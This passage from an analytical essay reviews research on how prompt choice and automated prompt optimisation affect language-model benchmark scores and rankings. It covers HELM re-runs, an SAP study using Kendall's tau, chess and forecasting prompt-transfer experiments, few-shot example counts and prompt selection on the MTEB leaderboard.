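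The optimisers had no access to the test questions, and HELM's software scored every answer. But some of the tuning sets were tiny. MMLU-Pro had 35 training and 35 validation questions, far fewer than the 200 or more that DSPy's developers suggest for MIPROv2. With 35 questions, each answer changes the score by almost three percentage points, so the optimiser was unlikely to distinguish a good prompt from a slightly better one.

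With each model's best method, the average gain over HELM's baseline was 6 percentage points. Gains ranged from 2.3 points for o3 Mini to 12.6 for Qwen3 4B, and the ranking of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. (The paper's first version, called *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, had only four models and lower figures: 4 points and three benchmarks.)

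These gains are slightly overstated, because each model's "best method" is the one with the highest test score, and that score partly reflects luck. HELM's own prompt is one of the five methods, so the gain can never be negative.

Aali and colleagues also compare Qwen3 4B with larger models on HELM's public leaderboard. With a MIPROv2 prompt, the small model slightly exceeds DeepSeek-R1's 78.4% and gets close to GPT-4o's 81.7%. They reasonably present this as a sign of how much the prompt matters. But the comparison mixes differences between prompts with differences between models, because only Qwen3 4B had a tuned prompt.

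### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 Mini

The scores of these two models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA show how a ranking can change and how hard it is to be sure the change is real. All figures are percentages.

| Method | MMLU-Pro: Claude | MMLU-Pro: o3 Mini | GPQA: Claude | GPQA: o3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | 76.3 | 77.1 | 57.0 | 57.6 |
| Zero-Shot Predict | 77.7 | 78.4 | 62.1 | 66.6 |
| Zero-Shot CoT | 79.7 | 76.2 | 61.4 | 66.4 |
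| BFRS | 80.1 | 76.5 | 64.1 | 65.5 |
| MIPROv2 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 61.9 | 68.4 |

On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini leads Claude by 0.8 points with HELM's prompt, but Claude leads by 2.2 when each model gets its best prompting method. On GPQA, the same change widens o3 Mini's lead from 0.6 points to 4.3.

None of these four leads is statistically secure. On MMLU-Pro, the 95% confidence intervals for Claude's best score (80.6 ± 2.5) and o3 Mini's (78.4 ± 3.1) overlap. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two scores are indistinguishable, but the margin of error on the difference is √(2.5² + 3.1²), or about 4 points, which is larger than the lead of 2.2. On GPQA, which has only 446 test questions, the margin is about 6 points and the lead is 4.3. Both models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would give narrower margins, but probably not narrow enough to show whether o3 Mini's original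 lead of 0.8 points on MMLU-Pro was real. Since the two models were practically tied to begin with, the change in their ranking is weak evidence of a real difference between them.

Comparing the models row by row in the table is more convincing than comparing their best scores. Asking for a chain of thought raises Claude 3.7 Sonnet's MMLU-Pro score by 3.4 points and lowers o3 Mini's by 0.9, and Claude leads under all three methods that include a chain of thought. With MIPROv2 the lead is 4.5 points, just outside the margin of error. This pattern makes sense because Claude, as tested here, reasoned only when the prompt asked for it, while o3 Mini reasoned anyway.

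o3 Mini's gain on GPQA is more surprising. Its score rises by nine points, or about 40 questions, between HELM's baseline and Zero-Shot Predict. The two methods use the same instruction, without examples or a request for reasoning, and differ only in the template around the question. The new template most likely made o3 Mini put its answers in a form that the scorer could read, which would mean that the scorer had marked some right answers wrong in the baseline. o3 Mini's average over all seven benchmarks was also highest with Zero-Shot Predict, so its whole 2.3-point average gain came from the change of template.

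### How much of the gain was chain of thought

Chain of thought raised average accuracy from 61.4% to 66.2%. The optimisers, with prompts ten times as long, reached 66.3%. (The headline gain of 6 points is larger than the difference between these averages, probably because it credits each model with whichever method suited it best.)

Aali and colleagues checked this on MedCalc-Bench by running the optimised prompts with and without the reasoning step, keeping the instructions and examples the same. Across prompts, GPT-4o averaged 19.9% without reasoning and 26.8% with it, while Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% and 21.7%. Reasoning also reduced the standard deviation across prompts, from 1.0 points to 0.2 for GPT-4o and from 3.5 to 1.0 for Qwen3 4B.

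Most of the effect in this study came from 26 extra tokens that asked the model to reason first, though a reader who sees "optimised prompts" in the summary could easily imagine a sophisticated search finding hidden ability. Optimisation did sometimes add more. On MMLU-Pro, solved examples raised GPT-4o's score from 67.6% with chain of thought alone to 71.1%, and Aali and colleagues note that optimisation can still help small open models meaningfully.

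Aali and colleagues conclude that HELM underestimates models, but their baseline was only one of its several configurations, the commonly reported one without reasoning or examples. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) already had models write a chain of thought for competition maths. Adding the same step to the other benchmarks would have closed most of the gap with a single shared prompt, at almost no extra cost and without tuning the prompt to any model.

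### Kendall's tau and the SAP study

Sadjoli and colleagues, from Stanford and the software company SAP, tested whether a standard prompt leads a company to choose the wrong model. They ran five models on eight datasets, and call the models A to E for confidentiality. A to C are closed models, D is an open model with 8 billion parameters, and E is an open model with 123 billion. Three datasets are public (GSM8K, OpenbookQA and five subjects from MMLU). The other five come from SAP's business and cover tasks such as routing requests to a digital assistant, answering questions about product documentation and extracting data from delivery notes.

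The researchers used TextGrad to optimise the instructions alone. In this method a critic model, here GPT-4o, comments on the answers and proposes a revised instruction. They kept a revision only if it scored higher on up to 100 validation questions. On the three public datasets, they also used a light version of MIPRO to tune instructions and examples together.

They then measured how far the ranking after tuning resembled the ranking before, using Kendall's tau. To calculate it, take every possible pair of models and check whether the same one is ahead in both rankings. If C pairs keep their order, D pairs reverse it and there are no ties,

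τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

It is 1 if every pair keeps its order, −1 if every pair reverses and 0 if there are as many reversals as agreements. Here are the GSM8K scores, in per cent, before and after tuning the instructions:

| Model | Standard prompt | Tuned instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83.33 | 82.00 |
| B | 85.00 | 89.67 |
| C | 80.67 | 85.67 |
| D | 81.33 | 93.00 |
| E | 81.33 | 88.67 |

Five models make ten pairs. Five pairs keep their order and four reverse it, because A falls behind C, D and E, and D overtakes B. The remaining pair, D and E, was tied before tuning. To account for the tie, the denominator of τ is the square root of the product of the untied pairs in each ranking, 9 before tuning and 10 after, so τ = (5 − 4) / √(9 × 10) = 0.105.

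Across the eight datasets, tau ranged from −0.40 on a task where the model plays a consultant to 0.95 on request routing, with a mean of 0.23. At that mean, about 62% of pairs would keep their order if there were no ties, compared with 50% by chance. Tuning instructions and examples together gave a mean tau of 0.36 on the three public datasets. The MMLU value of 0.80 raises this mean, and the other two datasets average 0.15. Readers can't check the MMLU value because the paper's table of scores repeats GSM8K figures in most of the MMLU columns.

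### The case for optimising every model first

Sadjoli and colleagues recommend optimising the prompt for each model before any evaluation meant to choose a model for an application. A company that will tune its prompt needs the model with the highest S(M, P\*), but a benchmark with one fixed prompt identifies the model with the highest S(M, P0). These can be different models because tuning helps some much more than others, so the company has to tune the prompt for each model before comparing scores.

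Their scores can also be used to estimate how much performance a company could lose by choosing a model under the standard prompt, which tau doesn't measure. Suppose the company picks the leader under that prompt and then tunes only that model's prompt. The table shows the score it would get and the score it could have had, which differ on these four datasets.

| Dataset | Leader with standard prompt | That model after tuning (%) | Best model after tuning (%) | Loss (points) |
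|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | B | 89.67 | 93.00 (D) | 3.3 |
| OpenbookQA | C | 95.80 | 97.20 (B) | 1.4 |
| Text-to-SQL | C | 67.38 | 72.59 (E) | 5.2 |
| Copilot Consultancy | C | 64.86 | 71.28 (E) | 6.4 |

On the consultancy task, model C drops from first place to last after tuning. On both request routing and help documents, two models tie for first under the standard prompt. One of them still leads after tuning, and the company would have lost less than a point by picking the other.

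These losses would matter to a company that tunes its prompts, but they don't justify tuning prompts in a test of how well models perform for ordinary users.

Several of the largest gains came from fixing the output format. On GSM8K, the scorer takes the last number in each response. In one problem, model D correctly worked out that 91 trees were left, but its final sentence said that Tom had 91 trees "after 10 years", so the scorer took 10 as the answer and marked it wrong. With a tuned instruction to make the final answer stand out at the end, model D rose from 81% to 93% and into first place. On delivery notes, model B had been returning empty values, and its score rose from 24.6% to 73.1% when the new prompt fixed this. These are real improvements for a company whose software has to read the output, but they show very little about which model is better at arithmetic or at reading delivery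 notes.

The optimiser can create the same kind of problem. One tuned MMLU prompt didn't make it clear that its solved questions were only examples, so model E answered all of them before the real one. The scorer took the first answer it found, which was usually the answer to one of the examples.

### What five models and single runs can support

With only five models, reversing one pair changes tau by 0.2. Two random rankings of five models have an average tau of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.41, so the value for any single dataset means little. The mean over eight datasets is more reliable, but it is still based on 80 pairs of scores, all from the same five models.

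The models' GSM8K scores under the standard prompt were also close together, between 80.67% and 85.00%, on a test of 300 questions where each score has a margin of error of about 4 points. A different set of 300 questions could change the ranking even with the same prompt. Sadjoli and colleagues did not measure this effect, so it is unclear how much of the low tau is due to tuning. Some of the change on GSM8K is surely real, since model D's final lead of 11 points over model A is far too large to be chance. But the consultancy task, which had the largest reversal, had only 74 test items, and another language model graded them.

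The Text-to-SQL result has a more basic flaw, which is that nearly every test item had already been used in tuning. Sadjoli and colleagues tested on all 56 items in the dataset, but they had also used 47 of them for training and 7 for validation. Their claim that optimisation raised the top score on every dataset is also slightly too strong, because the top score on OpenbookQA fell from 97.4% to 97.2% with tuned instructions.

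They acknowledge that they ran each optimisation once, with one critic model, and included no reasoning models. Aali and colleagues also ran theirs once, and their confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for random variation between searches, which can be large. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, repeated one of their prompt searches with different random seeds on a financial analysis task. Some runs scored near 0.57 and others near 0.13, while the original prompt scored 0.67. That search was unusually unstable, and a version that started from the original prompt stayed stable, but a researcher who ran the unstable search once could not have known which kind of run it was. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) suggests, as a simple precaution, ranking prompts by the lower end of their confidence intervals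 instead of by their average scores, so that a lucky result on a few questions counts for less.

### Evidence that prompts matter less

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) reached a less alarming conclusion in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector from Bundesdruckerei, Germany's state-owned security printer. To check how far the benchmark's rankings depend on the prompt, they had 15 models summarise EU legal documents from a dataset of 850, using three prompts: a generic one, the benchmark's usual one and a specific one that asked for four set sections. The overall score averages three measures of quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

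More specific prompts raised the average score from 0.673 to 0.681 and then 0.694. A typical model scored 0.034 higher with its best prompt than with its worst. The best model scored 0.242 higher than the worst model, so the prompt effect was about 14% of the model effect. Kendall's tau between the rankings from different prompts averaged 0.68, which means roughly 84% of pairs of models kept their order. Strong models stayed near the top and weak ones near the bottom whichever prompt they got.

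Individual models still moved by up to seven places. This is consistent with the 14% figure because the middle of the table is crowded. Even if the 15 models were evenly spaced between the best and the worst, neighbours would be only 0.017 apart, and a change of 0.034 would move a model two places. In the real ranking, Dalerci and colleagues found that changes of 0.01 to 0.02 could move a mid-table model several places. They recommend reading the results as broad tiers, which seems right and would be good advice for most leaderboards.

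The 14% depends heavily on which models are in the test. The 15 models range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, so the gap between best and worst was bound to be large. If the list had contained only the top five, the same prompt effect could have accounted for most of the difference between them. MÖVE also gave every model the same three prompts, so its test could not measure the effect of optimising prompts for each model, which changes rankings because it helps some models more than others.

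The two values of tau, 0.23 and 0.68, don't really conflict. Sadjoli and colleagues compared a few models with similar scores and tuned each prompt separately, while Dalerci and colleagues compared many models whose strength varied widely and reworded a shared prompt. Both results fit the view that prompts can change the order of models with similar scores but rarely lift a weak model above a strong one.

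Scoring rules also account for some of the disagreement. Hua and colleagues, who traced much of the variation between reworded prompts to rigid scoring, compared the model rankings that different prompt templates produced. They used Spearman's correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, which runs from −1 to 1. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between templates was 0.30 with scoring by option probabilities and 0.92 with a language model as judge. On the harder GPQA questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so better scoring reduced the disagreement there but didn't remove it.

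A model used as a judge also needs a prompt, so its rankings can depend on wording too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranked four models in a model-judged test of reading comprehension under five rewordings of the prompt. The average tau between the rankings was only 0.18, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. With only four models and 100 samples, the test shares the weakness of the SAP study, but it is still a reason not to treat a model judge as a neutral fix.

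### Results on 2026 models

The models in both re-runs are now old. SAP's five models date from 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3 Mini date from early 2025. No one seems to have repeated the full HELM study on the frontier models of 2026, and an official repeat is unlikely because HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Researchers have run smaller tests on newer models, and most found less gain from optimised prompts.

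The largest part of the HELM gain may no longer be available. It was the difference between models' scores when they reasoned and their scores when they answered directly, and Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. Even when told to give only the final answer and show no working, 29 open models wrote a long response about a third of the time.

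Ariel and colleagues also forced direct answers by writing the start of the answer for the model and stopping the model after 16 tokens. On competition maths, Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship with its reasoning mode off, scored 2.7 points higher with chain of thought than when asked for a direct answer, and 16.0 points higher than when forced to give one. For about one in five pairs of open models, the method also changed which model gained more. An elicitation gain measured from a "no reasoning" baseline, as in the HELM study, therefore depends on how much the model still reasons under the baseline prompt.

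Yang and Li tested whether prompt optimisers improve models that reason by default. On Alibaba's qwen3.8-flash, none of four kinds of optimiser, including GEPA, produced a significant gain on three business tasks. The model already solved all 60 problems from the AIME maths competition, so a better prompt couldn't raise its score. On 190 questions from GPQA, GEPA rewrote the prompt for 28 rounds without replacing the original. Yang and Li attribute the lack of gains to the kind of error that remains. A prompt can correct a misunderstood format or instruction, but it can't supply facts the model lacks or make room for an answer cut short by a token limit. This would also explain the SAP results, where several of the biggest gains came from fixing formats.

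The one large gain was with OpenAI's gpt-6, where GEPA raised the score on the financial analysis task from 0.70 to 0.84. The new prompt included some of the grading rules, which GEPA had inferred from the feedback. Without that passage the score was 0.81, so 0.03 of the 0.14 gain came from satisfying the grader and the rest from clearer instructions about the task.

These results call for some caution because most of Yang and Li's comparisons used just 20 test examples, too few to detect a modest gain. They also had to exclude several gpt-6 runs because the service that supplied the model had switched to a different one without notice during an outage. In another case, the same prompt on the same GPQA questions scored 0.87 and then 0.65 two days later, a difference far larger than any prompt made in their GPQA test. The provider had apparently changed something on its side.

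Other tests gave similar but inconclusive results. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) found no statistically significant gain from optimisation for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7. However, the two datasets had only 40 and 49 cases, and GPT-5.5's rise from 61% to 67% on one of them could be a real improvement that the test was too small to confirm. On that dataset, Sonnet's lead over GPT-5.5 shrank from ten points to two.

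The trend also differs between developers. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) repeated an earlier software engineering study with successive generations of models. Structured prompts helped newer GPT models less than older ones, and sometimes worsened their results, while Qwen models still benefited substantially from solved examples. If this holds more widely, a shared prompt with examples would favour Qwen over GPT in a way it didn't a few years ago.

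Optimised prompts can also change rankings. Lesort and colleagues gave chess puzzles to eight models and found that an optimised prompt significantly improved four of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two models that had started ahead of it.

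## Whether a prompt tuned on one model helps another

Tuning a prompt for each model is expensive. If optimised prompts contained general advice about a task, an evaluator could tune one prompt, give it to every model and still have a fair comparison that elicits strong performance from each. But an optimiser keeps anything that raises the score of the model it is tuning for, which may include a fix for an error that only that model makes, such as putting the answer in the wrong place. Using such a prompt for every model would favour the one it was tuned on.

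Researchers can test whether a prompt tuned on one model helps another by giving it to the second model unchanged. In such tests, some prompts help nearly every model, while others give little help to models other than the one they were tuned on. Even a prompt that helps every model can help some far more than others.

### Chess prompts on other models

Lesort and colleagues ran such a test in October 2026 with their chess puzzles. A model gets the position as text, with a list of the legal moves, and has to name the best one. Each puzzle takes one to five moves, and a model solves it only if every move matches the reference solution. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was not one of the eight models tested, wrote any new instructions.

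The table gives each model's accuracy with the shared starting prompt and with whichever of the six optimisers did best for it, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Starting prompt (%) | Best optimiser (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84 | 5.90 | 0.06 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.27 | 9.30 | 2.03 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47 | 10.44 | 1.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63 | 12.28 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49 | 16.28 | 1.79 |
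| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30 | 33.87 | 7.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72 | none better | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.90 | 32.74 | 0.84 |

Only the gains for Jev, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini were statistically significant, and the tests did not adjust for trying several optimisers on each model.

For the transfer test, the researchers ran each model's highest-scoring prompt unchanged on the other models. GPT-5.6 Luna's highest-scoring prompt was the starting prompt, so the researchers tested Luna with the other models' prompts but had none from Luna to test. The remaining seven prompts were each run on seven new models, giving 49 prompt-model pairs. Accuracy rose in 31 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. If the prompts contained nothing of general use, rises should be no more common than falls, so the prompts probably contain some general advice. The evidence is modest because all 49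 results depend on only seven prompts.

The prompt tuned on Jev transferred best, raising the accuracy of all seven other models by between 0.18 and 3.10 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved most, from 14.49% to 17.59%, or about 17 more puzzles out of 559. Its new score was also higher than the 16.28% it averaged with its own best optimiser. The prompt tuned on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain of all on its own model but lowered the accuracy of five of the other seven.

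The kinds of prompt involved may explain this. Jev chooses from the list of legal moves instead of writing text, so an optimiser can't raise its score by fixing malformed answers and has to find better chess advice. GEPA, which did best for Jev, mostly writes instructions. Flash Lite's best optimiser produced prompts in which solved puzzles made up about 78% of the length, and such prompts may suit the way one model uses examples. Lesort and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

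The researchers also chose the prompts for the transfer test by their scores on the test puzzles. This could slightly inflate even the gains on other models, because those models answered the same 559 puzzles, and a prompt that happened to suit those puzzles would seem to suit chess in general. Testing the prompts on fresh puzzles, which the researchers' scripts can generate, would show whether this happened.

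### From puzzles to games

A tuned prompt can also be too specific to the questions used for tuning. To test for this, Lesort and colleagues had three of the improved models play the chess engine Stockfish from ten starting positions, three times each, for up to ten moves. They measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's choice, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn).

No model's average improved significantly. Flash Lite's loss per move went from 56 centipawns to 53. DeepSeek lost by checkmate in six of 30 games instead of nine, and Qwen in nine instead of 14, but differences of that size could easily be chance. The games were few and short, so the test could have missed a modest improvement. Still, a lack of transfer would be understandable, because a puzzle always has a winning idea and most positions in a game don't, so advice to look for forcing moves first may help less in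 a game.

### Forecasting prompts from GPT-4.1

Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, tuned prompts for yes-or-no questions about future events, with 112 questions for training and 230 for the final test. Each model received recent news along with the question. The control prompt was the one Metaculus already used for its own forecasting bots, whereas the chess study used a bare instruction. An optimiser drafted 25 alternatives, then repeatedly altered and combined the five best until it had tried 100. Wilson then ran the top few on the test questions.

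The questions were still open, so Wilson scored the models against the forecast of the Metaculus community. If the community's probability is c and the model's is p,

score = 100 × [c(log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c)(log₂(1 − p) + 1)]

A forecast of 50% always scores 0. If the community's forecast is 80%, a model that agrees scores 27.8 and one that gives 60% scores 14.6, but one that gives 99% scores −34, so overconfidence lowers the score sharply. Copying the community on every test question would have scored 38.8 on average. The score measures agreement with the community rather than accuracy, so it would penalise a model that forecast better than the community.

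In this table, the tuned prompts are those optimised for the model in that row, and the error bars are 90% confidence intervals.

| Model | Control prompt | First tuned prompt | Second tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.35 ± 7.96 | 0.40 ± 7.09 | 11.72 ± 4.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.02 ± 6.28 | 21.53 ± 4.02 | 19.72 ± 4.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.30 ± 3.90 | 16.28 ± 6.63 | 18.11 ± 3.52 |

GPT-4.1-nano gained 18 points, well beyond the margin of error. GPT-4.1 gained 6.5 points, which is within the margin of about 7.5 points if its two scores are treated as independent. DeepSeek-R1 gained nothing from 100 attempts. It leads GPT-4.1 by five points with the control prompt and trails by one point when each model's best score is used, but neither difference is statistically significant.

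Wilson then gave the two prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 to four other models. Both prompts beat the control prompt on GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, which are also OpenAI models, but did worse than the control on Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Wilson tentatively suggests that a prompt transfers to models from the same provider but not to others.

DeepSeek-R1 is poor evidence for a provider effect, because it also did worse with the prompts tuned for it. The control prompt may suit it better. Without DeepSeek-R1, the case rests on Claude Sonnet 4 alone. The chess results don't fit the idea very well either, since Jev's prompt helped models from six companies.

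### How much of a gain carries over

Other experiments give a rough estimate of how much of a prompt's advice is general. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) turned models' reasoning on programming problems into written advice, and tested the advice on the model it came from and on three others. The average gain was 3.5 points with a model's own advice and 1.3 with another model's. The share that carried over varied a lot by task. On predicting the errors a program would raise, a model's own advice added 6.0 points and another model's added 4.4. On predicting a program's input, a model's own advice added 3.5 points, while another model's lowered the score by 0.7.

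Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found even less transfer. They ran GEPA separately for eleven models on a test of whether a statement follows from a passage, then tried every model's prompt on every other model. A prompt tuned on another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average compared with the standard prompt. Prompts could also transfer from one model to another but not in the other direction. Each search ran for only 20 steps, so longer searches might have found better prompts.

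The strongest evidence for transfer comes from IBM. In *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts on the cheapest model in a group and used them unchanged on more expensive ones. In 36 of 48 cases, the transferred prompt matched or beat a prompt tuned on the expensive model itself. For the groups of paid models, tuning on the cheapest model also cost at most a fifth as much.

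The comparison is not quite as clean as it sounds. In most of those cases, the cheap search also had a stronger model writing the prompts. On a test of following instructions, the researchers separated the two effects, with Claude Haiku 4.5 answering the final questions each time:

| Model that tried out the prompts | Haiku wrote the prompts (%) | Sonnet 5 wrote the prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 39.5 | 54.6 |
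| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1 | 56.0 |

Tuning on the much weaker nano lowered scores by only 1.4 points when Sonnet 5 wrote the prompts, but by 7.6 points when Haiku wrote them. So the quality of the writer mattered more than the choice of model to tune on, though Haiku's own prompts were still slightly better on average.

Oved and colleagues hypothesise that a weak model fails wherever a prompt is vague, so the optimiser makes the instructions explicit, and a stronger model can then follow them easily. This would also fit the chess prompt that was moved from Jev to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that started with twice Jev's accuracy. But evaluators usually want to compare models of similar strength, and they note that earlier work found much worse transfer between such models.

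Some of what transfers may be very basic. In *UPA*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for writing, role-play and humanities questions with GPT-4o-mini and used them on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge model preferred the results to those of a plain prompt in 55–85% of comparisons, but to those of an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt in only 52.5–64.2%.

### The best number of examples

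Even without tuning, an evaluator who gives every model the same few-shot prompt has to decide how many solved examples to include. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, tested how much that decision matters. In July 2026 they had five models sort 200 news articles into four categories, with the same instruction and zero to eight examples. They measured performance with F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and account for both wrong labels and missed articles in each category.

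| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | Best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 | 0 |

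Llama 3.3 70B comes first with no examples and last with two. Llama 3.1 8B is last with none and third with two.

The range from zero to eight somewhat overstates the disagreement, because GPT-4o-mini's gain from eight examples and Gemini's gain from two are both small enough to be due to chance. The large effects are in the Llama models, and for those it matters whether the scoring program could read the answers.

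The original parser failed to find a category in 19.5% of Llama 3.3 70B's replies with no examples and in 76% with five. Going from zero to five examples lowered the model's score from 0.796 to 0.256 with that parser and from 0.907 to 0.785 with a corrected one. Parsing failures therefore caused more than three quarters of the apparent drop at five examples and, by the same calculation, more than a third of that at two. The model scored highest with no examples with either parser.

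Dwivedi and Soni treat the rest of the drop as a real loss of accuracy, but this is uncertain because their corrected parser takes the first category name it finds. If a reply mentions "world" before answering "Business", it counts as World. Their explanation of the original fault is also inconsistent with the code they print, which looks for a category name anywhere in the reply and so should have found "World" in the sample reply they say it missed. Llama 3.3 70B also scored lower with examples in the comparison of 12 models on news and legal texts, so the pattern isn't confined to this experiment, whatever its cause.

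Gemini and GPT-4o-mini had no parsing failures. The paper gives no failure rates for the other two Llama models. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.525 to 0.865 with a single example, which seems to have taught it the answer format rather than how to classify news. Dwivedi and Soni interpret the rise the same way.

### Why a shared few-shot prompt can favour some models

Each column of that table compares the models under identical conditions, which is the usual standard of fairness, yet the best model is not the same in every column. Evaluators who chose two examples out of habit would have ranked Llama 3.3 70B last without favouring any other model.

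Examples in a prompt can also change the size of a lead without changing which model leads. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), eight solved examples raised the small Qwen3.5 2B from 63.7% to 78.6% on easy logic problems, but raised the larger Qwen2.5 32B only from 95.0% to 96.0%. The gap shrank from 31 points to 17, partly because the stronger model had little room to improve.

Examples in a prompt can lower the scores of models that reason before answering. They raised GPT-4's score on MedQA but lowered o1-preview's. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), every reasoning model tested did worse on competition maths and graduate-level science questions when the prompt included worked solutions, and adding more solutions lowered scores further. A shared prompt full of worked solutions would therefore favour models that don't reason by default. Examples can still help recent models. In *Few-Shot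 Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% on a graph-tracking task with 32 examples and its reasoning switched off, and examples also substantially helped the two other recent commercial models.

Removing the examples can also distort a comparison. A zero-shot test would have given Llama 3.1 8B a score of 0.525 on a task where it scored 0.865 after seeing one example. It is sensible to test all the models with several different numbers of examples and trust a ranking only if it stays the same. *Measured or Real?* (2026) argues that anyone reporting a ranking must at least state the prompt setting.

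A shared optimised prompt can still favour some models over others, even if it was tuned on a model outside the comparison. Jev's chess prompt added 3.10 points to DeepSeek V4 Pro's score but only 0.18 to that of the model it helped least. Using it to compare the other seven models would therefore have moved the gap between those two by almost three points.

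## Scores that developers report with their own prompts

A shared prompt can favour some models by accident, but developers announcing a new model have more control over the comparison because they choose their own model's prompt and often take their rivals' scores from elsewhere. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, reviewed 40 randomly chosen technical reports on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Only eight teams had re-run the competing models under one setup, and 22 had copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Language models did most of the reading for this review, so the counts could be slightly off.

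Whether copied scores are misleading depends on how much a well-chosen prompt can change a ranking and how often developers report scores that nobody else can reproduce.

### Choosing prompts on the MTEB leaderboard

Text-embedding models, such as the small one that finds similar questions in Medprompt, turn texts into numbers for searching documents or grouping them by topic. Many recent ones also take a short instruction before the text, such as "Classify the sentiment of this tweet:", and the numbers change with the instruction.

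The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) ranks embedding models on a public leaderboard. It tests each model with one prompt per task, which comes either from the task or from whoever submitted the model. Developers can therefore try many prompts and submit the one that works best.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, simulated the effect on the ranking. They ran six small open models on 11 English tasks covering search, classification, clustering and sentence similarity. Three language models wrote the prompts, which averaged eight words, and about 40 per task remained after they removed near-duplicates. A model earned one point on each task for every model it beat, and models were ranked by their average points across the tasks.

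In both settings, one favoured model gets its best prompt on each task. The other models keep their default prompts in the realistic setting and get their worst prompts in the adversarial setting. Each row of the table shows a model's average place in the ranking when it is the favoured one, over 1,000 random resamplings of the tasks and prompts.

| Favoured model | All models on default prompts | Own best, others default | Own best, others worst |
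|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM mini | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| E5 large | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| BGE large | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| BGE base | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| BGE small | 5.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

In the realistic setting, BGE small rises from last place to fourth and BGE base from fifth to fourth, while the top three models keep their places. On these averages, tuning one model's prompts only reorders the three BGE models, which all come from the same developer. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen write that BGE large climbs from fifth to third and overtakes E5 large, but their table of averages doesn't support this, since BGE large is still behind at 3.9 to E5 large's 3.1. However, a model can gain only a few places in a group of six, and the same improvement could move it further on a full leaderboard where many scores are close together.

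Much of the BGE models' gain came from replacing an unsuitable default prompt. MTEB ran them with "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:" on every task, including those unrelated to search. On tweet sentiment, BGE base scored 0.417 with that prompt and 0.518 with "Label this example:". A developer who made that change would be correcting an unfairly low score.

In the adversarial setting, any of the six models can come first, mainly because the other models' scores collapse. On a task of finding arguments about controversial questions, BGE small scored 0.576 with its default prompt and 0.009 with one that began "Retrieve relevant argument in eng". That instruction looks reasonable, and a researcher who tried only that prompt might have concluded that the model was useless for search.

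Contributors to MTEB set prompts only for their own models, so they cannot give rivals poor ones. But somebody who runs all the models for a paper or a launch announcement controls every prompt. Giving every rival the worst of 40 prompts is an extreme case, which Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present as an upper bound on manipulation. Still, the difference between the last two columns shows that poor prompts for the baselines can change a ranking far more than a good prompt for one's own model.

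Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also found that most models' published scores were above their median across the 40 or so prompts. They compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report the one that gives a significant result, and add that developers can do it unintentionally. But there are other possible explanations. On two of the sentence-similarity tasks, the default prompt was the best one for all six models, which could happen because developers trained their models with similar prompts. An above-median score means that users should expect worse results with other prompts, but it doesn't show that anyone chose the prompt for its score.

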